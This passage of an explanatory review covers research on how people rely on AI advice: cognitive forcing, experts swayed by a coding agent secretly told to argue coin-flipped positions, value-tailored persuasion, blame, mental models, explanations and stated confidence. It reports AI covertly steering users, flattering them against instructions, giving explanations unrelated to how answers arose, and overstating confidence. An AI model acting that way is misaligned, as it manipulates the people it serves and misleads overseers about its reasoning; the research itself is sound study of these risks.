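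ChatGPT's answers in this experiment were always right, so the results can't show whether trying alone first helps people resist an AI's errors. People mostly went wrong by trusting their first thought and not asking ChatGPT. A second look at the puzzle seems to have encouraged them to use good advice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, by contrast, doctors did no better when they gave their assessment before seeing the AI's. They had to read the AI's assessment in either order, so going first could not make them more likely to consult it.

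Forcing may be harder to design for longer AI output. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some of which contained planted errors such as a missing step. Before giving their verdict, some participants answered questions about what the plan assumed, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both and some did neither. Those who examined assumptions accepted flawed work less often than those who considered changes, but no group did significantly better than the group with no extra questions. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between tasks and participants, the questions about assumptions were associated with less accurate verdicts than no questions. Participants rated the combination as the most helpful, although it had no detectable benefit.

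Another approach is to show only part of a solution, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that this reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions in two studies, one on finding the shortest route through a network and one on correcting spelling and grammar. Forcing does not always help, however. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of the three forcing designs tested reduced the bias from AI recommendations.

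Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. For example, a system could ask for the person's own answer first when the AI is unsure, and otherwise show the AI's suggestion immediately. This would save time and avoid discouraging people from following good advice, but it would not help when the AI is confidently wrong, as it was in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

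## How AI changes judgement calls, priorities and responsibility

Shaw and Nave's puzzles had right answers, so the researchers could count how often a wrong reply led people to answer wrongly. Many decisions are judgement calls with no agreed answer, and competent people make them differently. For example, analysts have to choose how to measure a farm's productivity, and judges have to decide how much risk to accept so that someone can await trial at home.

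The concept of overreliance depends on there being a correct answer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) point out that some decisions have no single correct answer because the evidence supports several. In such cases, an analyst who makes a defensible choice hasn't made an error, whether they followed the AI's advice or rejected it.

Some decisions have no ground truth because the answer depends on what people value. In other cases one option is better, but nobody can tell which in time. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, as a case of the second kind. Some treatment strategies save more lives than others, but guidelines can't specify exactly how much fluid or which drugs a particular patient needs.

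Researchers can still measure whether advice changes these decisions. They can have an AI argue for one option to one group of people and for the opposite option to another, then compare the groups' choices.

### An agent with randomly chosen opinions

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what. The participants used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had joined an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to offer the service to everyone or discontinue it. The service would be worth offering if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but the board had not defined productivity.

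The analysts had to make four choices before giving a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and a Chinese news report, *现实版“思想钢印”！* (新智元, 2026), gives the share of analysts who followed the agent on each choice.

| Decision | Options | Went with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
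| How to compare farms | Changes over time, or levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Those enrolled, or the full membership | 81% |

Any of these choices could determine the recommendation. If the service raises yield per hectare by 5% and operating costs per hectare by 3%, yield per unit of cost rises by about 2%. The service then passes the board's test on yield per hectare but fails it on yield per unit of cost, though both calculations are correct.

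For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to raise its view when the analysis reached that decision and to make the best honest case for it. It could not invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report, adds that none of them guessed.

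Across the four decisions, analysts chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. Chance would give 50%. If 86% of people choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the other one, the coin flip makes a difference of 72 percentage points. That was also the trial's estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. In roughly 14% of decisions, then, the analyst went against the agent. In another 14% or so they would have made the same choice anyway, and in the remaining 72% the coin decided. (This assumes that nobody chose an option because the agent opposed it.)

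Analysts who had formed an opinion beforehand were still often swayed by the agent. In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. Analysts switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed and 6% of those where it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's recommendations where they differed from the plan.

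The agent was also randomly assigned a position on the final recommendation, but this had a weaker effect. When it favoured expanding the service, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it opposed expansion, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier choices had already largely determined the result. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four earlier positions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

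### What the analysts said about their choices

Afterwards, the researchers asked the analysts why they had chosen each option over the alternative. The analysts could not look back at the conversation, but they remembered most of their decisions accurately. In their explanations, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

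The other 85% may still have been aware of the agent's influence. The question asked for reasons, and people who find an argument convincing may give it without saying where they heard it. But a manager reading these explanations would have seen little sign that the agent had shaped the analysis. The analysts' confidence would not have helped either, because those who followed the agent on all four decisions averaged 71 and the rest averaged 73, on a scale where 0 meant no better than a coin flip and 100 meant staking their professional reputation.

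The trial's results don't show which analysts found the agent's case convincing and which simply went along with it. Going along was easy, because both options were reasonable and the agent was doing the coding. According to KIberblick, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. Because the agent usually gave its view first, many analysts probably had no opinion for it to overturn. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

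The researchers had told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary agent may do less forcefully. They used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and almost a third of them had two years' experience of analysis or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a trial of 50 people could easily miss a modest protective effect.

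The agent seems to have helped analysts as well as influenced them. Of another 11 analysts who chose to work without AI, six made serious errors in method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. Those without AI also took longer, with a median time of 90 minutes compared with 65. The analysts weren't randomly assigned, so these differences may partly reflect who chose to work alone. They are still a reason not to ban the agent to preserve independent judgement.

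### When everyone has the same advisor

For a single cooperative, following the agent may do no harm, since choosing at random between two defensible options is itself defensible. The problem is larger when many analysts use the same agent, because they may all make the same choices. In a separate check without assigned leanings, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

Suppose all analysts use an agent with the same four leanings and follow each one 86% of the time, independently of the others. About 55% of them will make the same four choices. If they chose by coin toss, about 6% would make any given set of four choices. Someone who reads ten of these analyses may repeat correlation neglect at the level of a whole field, by treating their agreement as ten separate judgements when most of it comes from one model.

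Other coding agents have defaults too. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), agents repeated Card and Krueger's study of the minimum wage and employment in fast-food restaurants. Of the several ways to count employment, the agents chose full-time-equivalent staff excluding managers 39% of the time, even when another measure gave a more statistically significant result. That choice may be sensible. But in a post about a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, Anthropic raises the concern that AI's distinctive analytical choices could shape what people collectively believe about the economy and society.

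Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's view first. The trial tested neither idea. In the 38 cases where analysts had already stated a preference, most still switched when the agent disagreed, which gives some reason to doubt that asking first is enough. Hearing a good argument for each side might help more, since the analysts mostly lacked a case for the other option.

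### What conversation adds to a recommendation

A chatbot's advice depends partly on what the user writes, whereas a risk score stays the same however the judge feels about the defendant. The student at the cinema, for example, may leave out a symptom. The user's opinions can also affect the advice. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) found that telling a coding agent about a prior belief moved its analysis towards that belief, without any request for a particular result. A researcher could then mistake a result shaped by their own belief for independent support.

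In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents neutral or biased prompts and found no statistically significant difference between the resulting analyses. With only 20 runs per condition, they could have missed a moderate effect, so the disagreement with studies that found one may be about how large and how common the effect is. Users can also object to advice after receiving it. *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (2026) notes that a person who challenges an agent may have no new evidence and an interest in the outcome. If the agent gives way, it will appear to agree with the person.

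Influence also runs towards the user. A chatbot can answer an objection, compare alternatives and return to its recommendation, which a score on a screen can't do. Previous studies have found that this sometimes helps people rely on advice more appropriately than a fixed explanation does, and sometimes makes them follow wrong advice more, according to Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*

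Their own experiment tested whether a chatbot has more influence when it adapts to the user. They asked 240 people to rank three anonymised pharmaceutical stocks, using real market data and arguments for and against each company. All six rankings appeared among the first answers, so none was the obvious choice. After discussing the stocks with an AI that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, participants ranked them again.

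For half the participants, the AI matched its speaking style to their personality. For an independently chosen half, it framed its arguments around their circumstances and values. It might present a company's steady income as security to a cautious investor and as a source of growth to an ambitious one. The recommendation and the evidence stayed the same.

Matching people's personality had no reliable effect on their rankings. When the AI tailored its arguments, the share of people who reconsidered rose from 35.0% to 59.2%, and the odds of moving further towards its ranking roughly doubled. Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced, but did not rate the AI as more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable.

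The AI's ranking had nothing to do with the person, and the AI used their values to make an arbitrary ranking sound suitable. The result therefore can't be explained by tailoring having improved the advice, as it can when someone who needs their savings next year should choose differently from someone who won't need them for decades. Personalisation may matter less elsewhere. Rahman and colleagues cite studies in which tailored political messages persuaded people no better than generic ones, and suggest that personal values may bear more directly on some decisions than on others.

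People can be drawn to an advisor that shares their values even when it recommends the opposite of what those values favour. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors discussing eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who put family first, one advisor recommended keeping the time because being present matters. A second gave the same advice, but because it would leave the person free for a bigger career opportunity later. A third recommended the promotion because the money would help care for the children.

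In 40% of cases, participants chose to ask the advisor that shared their values but recommended the opposite of the decision they were thought to favour. They chose each of the others about 30% of the time. This is a modest preference, and people may have wanted a fresh perspective from an advisor with the same values. The researchers also inferred the favoured decision from a questionnaire, and some participants would probably have decided otherwise. Still, together with the stock experiment, the result suggests that an AI could steer people's decisions by appealing to values they already hold.

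Talking with an AI about a decision can leave people less sure of it. In *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, Harari (2026) analysed a trial in which people followed the same programme of career reflection either with a GPT-4o agent or in a written survey. Those who used the agent ended up less committed to their plans and more doubtful. The agent was instructed to challenge people gently and not to flatter them, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. It also asked again when people hesitated over a decision, while the survey asked only once. The people it pressed most ended up the most doubtful, though they may have been the most doubtful to begin with.

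Serious harm to people's judgement seems rare. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* reports that an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found signs of distorted beliefs about reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations and of distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. The affected users initially rated these conversations positively, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*.

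### Giving one goal more weight

Advice can change what people care about in a decision as well as what they believe. A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial has to estimate the risk of a new crime and weigh it against the harm of detention, such as a lost job. A risk score informs only the estimate, but it may also affect how the judge weighs the two, because it puts a number on the risk and not on the harm.

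Suppose a judge regards a new crime as *k* times as bad as detaining someone who would have caused no trouble. If the chance of a new crime is *p*, detention does less expected harm than release when *kp* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means when

*p* > 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

With *k* = 4, the judge should detain people whose risk is above 20%. If seeing a risk score makes new crimes seem more important to the judge and raises *k* to 6, the threshold falls to about 14%. The judge now detains a defendant with a 17% risk, despite having learned nothing new about them.

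In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021), Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested whether seeing an algorithm's risk assessment changes how people weigh risk. They asked 2,140 members of the public to decide on pretrial release or government home improvement loans. In the pretrial cases, seeing the assessment made people respond more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, it made them more cautious in general, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. These shifts counteracted the potential benefit of more accurate predictions.

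Such an experiment can't show that the new weights are wrong, since people may have taken risk too lightly before. But a government that introduces a score to improve predictions probably doesn't intend to change how much its officials care about risk, and may not notice that it has. The participants were also lay people without a judge's training or habits.

Professionals may have firmer priorities. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing. The judges gave longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores, but they continued to treat young defendants leniently, although youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending. Judges have long regarded young people as less culpable, and a prediction of reoffending is no reason to abandon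 that view. Their leniency looks like a failure to use good advice only if the sole goal of sentencing is to prevent crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending, and the judges seemed to use them less over time.

In Dane County, too, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the algorithm's recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Their analysis used defendants' later behaviour to identify mistakes, so it also leaves out other things a judge may legitimately consider.

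AI can influence priorities without giving a score or a recommendation. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 25 physicians to think aloud while treating complex sepsis cases with several kinds of AI information, such as a patient's unusual features or what other doctors had done in similar cases. Some of this information led them to consider alternatives, and some helped them resolve contradictions in the evidence. Counting accepted and rejected recommendations would not measure these effects.

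### Blame and the wish to keep control

A decision-maker may also consider what will happen to them if they are wrong. AI advice changes this because it leaves a record. If a radiologist misses a tumour that the software marked, there is evidence that they ignored a warning, which there would not be if they had worked alone.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked about 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a written case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. In the brain bleed case, 56% sided against a radiologist who had worked without AI. That rose to 73% if an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed with it. If the AI had also missed the bleed, the figure was 50%, not significantly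 different from the result without AI. The lung cancer case showed the same pattern, with 65% siding against the radiologist without AI, 79% if the AI had detected the cancer, and 64% if it had missed it.

A radiologist who knew these figures would have a reason to follow up more of the AI's marks. Suppose they consider only blame and the cost of a further scan, and would normally order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 2%. If overruling the AI makes blame for a miss 1.3 times as likely (73 ÷ 56), that threshold falls to about 1.5%. The radiologist will then order scans for more patients, even if they think the AI's mark is worthless as evidence. To an observer, this would look like automation bias, but teaching the radiologist about the AI's errors would not remove the incentive.

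Jurors may need that information more. In the same study, participants who were told how often the AI raised false alarms tended to be less harsh on radiologists who had overruled it. They read short descriptions and did not deliberate as real juries do, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what a court would decide.

Advice can also protect people from blame for a mistake. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, the economist Alex Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by about 40%. Albright argues that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because they could point to it if a released defendant committed a violent crime. The mock jurors gave radiologists little such protection when the AI had made the same mistake.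 Perhaps this is because the public expects doctors to find a tumour that is there but doesn't expect judges to foresee every crime.

People's desire to avoid blame competes with their desire to stay in charge. Park and colleagues also asked participants which of the three advisors they would use for new tasks. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices when the AI would only give advice, but in 38% when it would act on their behalf. The tasks were imagined, and people may be less guarded when an agent could actually save them an hour of work.

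A little control over an algorithm may be enough to satisfy people. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had earlier shown that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it err. Their *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and that how much they could adjust them made little difference. The analysts working for the farming cooperative could overrule their agent at every step, but they mostly let it choose.

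KIberblick describes the researchers' concern that organisations assigning responsibility treat a signature on a recommendation as evidence of independent judgement, and that this evidence is becoming less reliable. The researchers propose that teams decide in advance which choices need a person's own judgement and allow time for it. Records could help if they covered agreement with the AI as well as disagreement. A hospital that asks radiologists to justify only the AI marks they overrule makes agreeing easier, and leaves a future jury with a list of overruled warnings but no record of how carefully the radiologists considered the marks they accepted.

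## What is not understood about the AI, and whether explanations help

To consider an AI's mark carefully, a radiologist needs some idea of when its marks are wrong. Knowing that the software is good in general is not enough, because the radiologist is deciding about one scan.

### A rule for each case

When a person and an AI disagree, the person should follow the AI if it is more likely than they are to be right on this case. Steyvers and Kumar describe ideal reliance in much the same way. The rule holds even if the person and the AI often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on cases like this one the AI is right with probability *a*, the person with probability *h*, and both at once with probability *b*. Then only the AI is right with probability *a* − *b*, and only the person with probability *h* − *b*. The AI's answer is the better bet whenever *a* is larger than *h*, whatever *b* is.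 (The rule treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a missed cancer is much worse than a false alarm, a doctor may reasonably follow up a mark that is probably wrong.)

People may be unable to apply this rule using only an overall accuracy figure. Suppose an AI is right in 90% of cases and a person in 80%, but the AI's errors cluster in a small group of unusual cases.

| Kind of case | Number | AI right | Person right |
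|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 900 | 882 | 720 |
| Unusual | 100 | 18 | 80 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 800 |

Someone who can't tell the unusual cases from the others does best by always following the AI, and gets 900 right. If they could recognise the unusual cases and use their own answer for those, they would get 962 right. Recognising them would not help if the AI were still right 90% of the time overall but equally accurate on both kinds of case.

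Overruling the AI in unusual cases can help even if a person sometimes misjudges which cases are unusual. Overruling it in all the unusual cases gains 62 correct answers, and overruling it in all the ordinary ones loses 162. A person who spots 80% of the unusual cases gains about 50, so they do better overall if they mistake fewer than about 30% of the ordinary cases for unusual ones.

Steyvers and Kumar divide the problem of AI-assisted decisions into three challenges, and reaching 962 requires meeting all of them. There must be cases where the person does better than the AI. The person needs a mental model good enough to know what those cases are like. And the interaction, including what the screen shows and when, has to help the person recognize such a case when it comes up. This is difficult because users often don't know when the AI fails, developers can't fully explain why a large model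 gave a particular answer, and researchers know little about how users' mental models form.

### What users can tell about the AI's mistakes

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to read a language model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. The questions were hard, and the models, which are now old, got between 50% and 63% of them right. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

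The researchers also measured how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones, by calculating how often they rated a randomly chosen right answer as more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 59% to 60%. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their own answers were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so the models contained useful information about likely errors that the explanations didn't convey.

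Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, which limited their ability to correct a wrong answer. On the multiple-choice questions where they overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

A conversation gives people more information for judging an AI's advice, but it may not help them much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with an advisor. Some participants talked to a language model that argued for the right answer in each of the first four conversations, and others talked to one that argued for the wrong answer in all four. When nobody told participants the correct answers, four rounds of bad advice did not make them noticeably warier. In the fifth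 conversation, the model that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the model that had always been right.

The questions were unusually hard to check. In a trial run, people got 47% of them right, no better than chance. Participants who were already very confident in their answers were harder to persuade of something false than of something true, so people seem able to resist bad advice when they have knowledge to test it against.

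Trusting all AI advice more, or all of it less, is no substitute for telling good advice from bad. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's first answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The earlier arithmetic predicts this pattern for someone who follows advice more often without knowing which advice is good.

Users' intuitions about AI also come from experience with people, and this misleads them. A person who can write poetry can nearly always do simple arithmetic. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) points out that people who see a language model write poems and answer intricate questions understandably assume it will get simple arithmetic right too. Researchers call such uneven ability "jagged", a word the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026)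 applies to capabilities that vary widely among tasks and contexts. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) describes the unevenness as local too, because a small change in phrasing or formatting can turn a right answer into a wrong one. The paper cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI helped management consultants with some realistic tasks and made them worse at others that looked similar.

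### What developers can explain

Developers can inspect every number inside a language model, but this doesn't show why it gave a particular answer. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) states that in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the system computes and uses them.

The paper studied networks on a task where those quantities are known. The correct prediction depended on both the board's current state and how the board had reached it. The networks' predictions were almost perfect on ordinary sequences, but the predicted probabilities were off by up to about 25 percentage points on sequences that the researchers had constructed to be difficult. Part of the failure came from an intermediate quantity that the networks had learned unevenly. The rest remained unexplained, although the task had been chosen to make explanation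 possible.

When asked for its reasons, a language model can write a fluent argument for an answer that came about in some other way. In Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the researchers first took the model's most probable answer and then prompted the model again to explain it, and participants read that explanation. In the trial with the farming cooperative, the agent argued for options that had been chosen by coin flip.

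Experimenters set up both situations, so the results show that a model's stated reasons can differ from what produced its answer, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

Whether an explanation needs to describe the model's actual process depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who asks a chatbot for a proof can check each step, and a valid proof supports its conclusion however the model arrived at it. But a bank that wants to know whether a model turned down an applicant because of their postcode is asking about the process itself. A plausible explanation that cites the applicant's income doesn't show whether the postcode affected the decision.

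### How users form mental models

Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026), in *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, reviewed 88 studies that tried to find out what people think AI systems do. They found that researchers use the concept of a mental model in different ways. Some test whether users understand a particular system, while others collect people's general theories about AI. Their choice of method depended more on the kind of system and the customs of their research community than on any theory of mental models.

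Methods for studying mental models include interviews, thinking aloud, drawings and tests of whether people can predict what the system will do. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027), a workshop proposal, argues that results are hard to compare because each method assumes something different about what a mental model is. A person may be good at predicting a system's errors but unable to draw how it works. The proposal also argues that misunderstandings do more harm when the AI is an agent. Programmers use a .gitignore file to list files that their version control software should ignore. A user who believes that a coding agent can't read the listed files may end up sending sensitive data to another company.

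The research has gaps in its topics as well as its methods. Holstein and Satzger (2025) write in *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* that most work has focused on designing the AI and how people work with it, and has treated the decision-maker as fixed. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little research has compared how different patterns of AI errors affect users. The clustered errors in the example above are one such pattern.

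The reliance rule mainly requires people to predict errors, and Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026) measured this ability directly in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*. They gave 45 people passages of spoken French with machine translations into English. Participants could send any sentence to a "professional" for retranslation before a separate program answered a question using only the translation. They earned up to 12 points if the program answered correctly, but each request reduced the reward, and they lost 6 points if they missed an error that made the program fail. To score well, they had to request retranslation only for errors that would make the program fail.

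Over 16 passages, people with intermediate or fluent French got better at this. Those with basic French did not, and tended to request more sentences to be safe. Participants mostly caught translations that were incomplete or sounded odd, which suggests that they would often miss a fluent mistranslation. Seeing a transcript of the French helped people learn. Highlighting the errors made them more accurate, but they relied on the highlights and learned less about the system. These comparisons are tentative because there were only four to seven people for each combination of language skill and aid.

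Explaining how a system works may not teach people when it fails. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested text with deliberate spelling or grammar mistakes. Some watched a video about how to use the assistant, and the others watched a longer video that also covered how it worked. Those who watched the longer video understood the system better, but they accepted more of the flawed suggestions and their letters contained more errors.

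The researchers suspect that understanding the system made people trust it too much. That is plausible, but the result needs repeating. In their pilot with eight people, the difference went the other way, and the longer video took more than twice as long to watch, which could have affected people's concentration. Still, a person could understand the system and trust it too much, because knowing that a model generates text from patterns in its training data isn't enough to spot a mistake in a particular sentence.

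### Whether explanations help

A 2021 experiment by Gagan Bansal and colleagues cast doubt on whether seeing why an AI gave an answer helps people accept it when the reasoning is good and reject it when the reasoning is bad. As Steyvers and Kumar describe it, showing people which features contributed to the AI's answer did not improve joint performance over showing them only the AI's confidence. The explanations made people more likely to accept the answer whether it was right or wrong.

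*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles by inferring the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing either a written explanation or a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI.

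| Stage | Correct | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy without making them more confident, while the explanation raised only their confidence. A second study, with 100 people, also found that adding an explanation to the answer had no significant benefit on these puzzles.

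Explanations worked much better with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Eighty people each answered ten questions with advice from an AI that was right on six of them.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Correct overall | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The AI's probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
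| An expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The AI's explanations helped people follow its good answers and correct its bad ones, and people scored well above the 60% that the AI scored alone. The study had no group working without AI, so it can't strictly establish synergy, but it would be surprising if people did better unaided than with the AI's answers. People still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

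Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations in words suit logic questions better than they suit visual patterns. A reader can compare a written argument with a written passage line by line, but has to turn a description of rotating shapes back into a picture first. If that is right, an explanation helps when checking it is easier than solving the problem. The two tasks used different models and different explanations, so the format may not fully explain the difference in results.

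Another possibility is that people need practice to use explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 decisions, with no practice and no outcome feedback, meaning participants weren't told the correct answer after each decision. Only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions with feedback. The table shows synergy as Hedges' *g*, with the range that has a 95% chance of containing the true value under the paper's statistical model.

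| Studies | Effect sizes | Synergy |
|---|---|---|
| All, without feedback | 272 | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) |
| All, with feedback | 98 | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Explanations without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

In studies that gave people explanations but no feedback, synergy was clearly negative. In studies that gave both, synergy tended to be positive, but the uncertainty range includes zero. Feedback made no detectable difference in studies without explanations. Berger and colleagues interpret this to mean that explanations become useful once people can learn from results whether the AI is reliable.

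This evidence is correlational, as the researchers acknowledge. None of the 74 papers randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using tasks that were easier to learn. The pattern kept its direction when the researchers adjusted for other features of the studies one at a time, which supports it, but 24 effect sizes are not many.

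Jones and colleagues did vary feedback experimentally. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21%. Feedback therefore taught them whether to trust the model. This is easier to learn than what the reliance rule requires, because each model was either always right or always wrong, so participants didn't have to work out which kinds of question it got wrong.

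Berger and colleagues conclude that experiments without feedback underestimate what people and AI can do together. That may be true for people who quickly find out whether they were right, such as weather forecasters. But judges deciding on bail often can't find out, so experiments without feedback are more realistic for decisions like theirs.

### Displayed confidence and sources

An AI can state how likely it is to be right instead of giving reasons. If that figure is accurate, the person has one of the two probabilities that the reliance rule compares and only needs to estimate their own chance of being right.

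In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people rated answers as less likely to be correct when they began with an admission of uncertainty. When the researchers selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, people's ratings were closer to the model's real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But people's own answers to the questions didn't improve, since knowing that the AI is probably wrong doesn't tell them the right answer. Longer explanations also raised people's confidence in the AI without helping them spot its errors, so a wordy model may seem more reliable than it is.

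The larger problem is that a model's stated confidence may be wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. They were more overconfident on harder questions, where people most want help and overconfidence does the most harm. Suppose a person is 83% likely to be right and knows it. If the AI states 88% confidence, under the rule they should switch to its answer, but if the AI is really only 79% likely to be right, they should have kept their own.

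*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and that models were more confident in their own answers than in the user's. Confident wording is also unreliable. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that GPT-4o, an older model, was wrong in about 15% of the answers it worded strongly.

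Internal probabilities were more informative in Steyvers and colleagues' study, but how informative they are depends on the model and the task. On Cohen and colleagues' logic questions, the AI often assigned a very high probability to a wrong option, and people who saw the probabilities did no better than those who saw only the answer. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities were more spread out. For these puzzles, the researchers later calculated how a fixed rule would have performed: take the AI's answer when the option it rated most probable is well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keep the person's. The rule would have scored 69.5%, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities, which shows that they didn't make full use of them.

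Part of the reason may be that people don't agree on what "confidence" means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who used chatbots. Some took a confidence percentage to mean the chance that the answer was right, some the share of the answer that was accurate, and some how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

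The researchers then showed 5,151 people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without an indication of its confidence or its sources. Both slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy people thought the chatbot was, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment did not measure decisions, so a confidence label could still affect what people do before they learn whether the answer is correct.

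People can check sources independently, but this takes effort, and links can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study by Kim and colleagues in which people who checked the sources got better at judging when to rely on the AI, though some overreliance remained.

### When the AI changes

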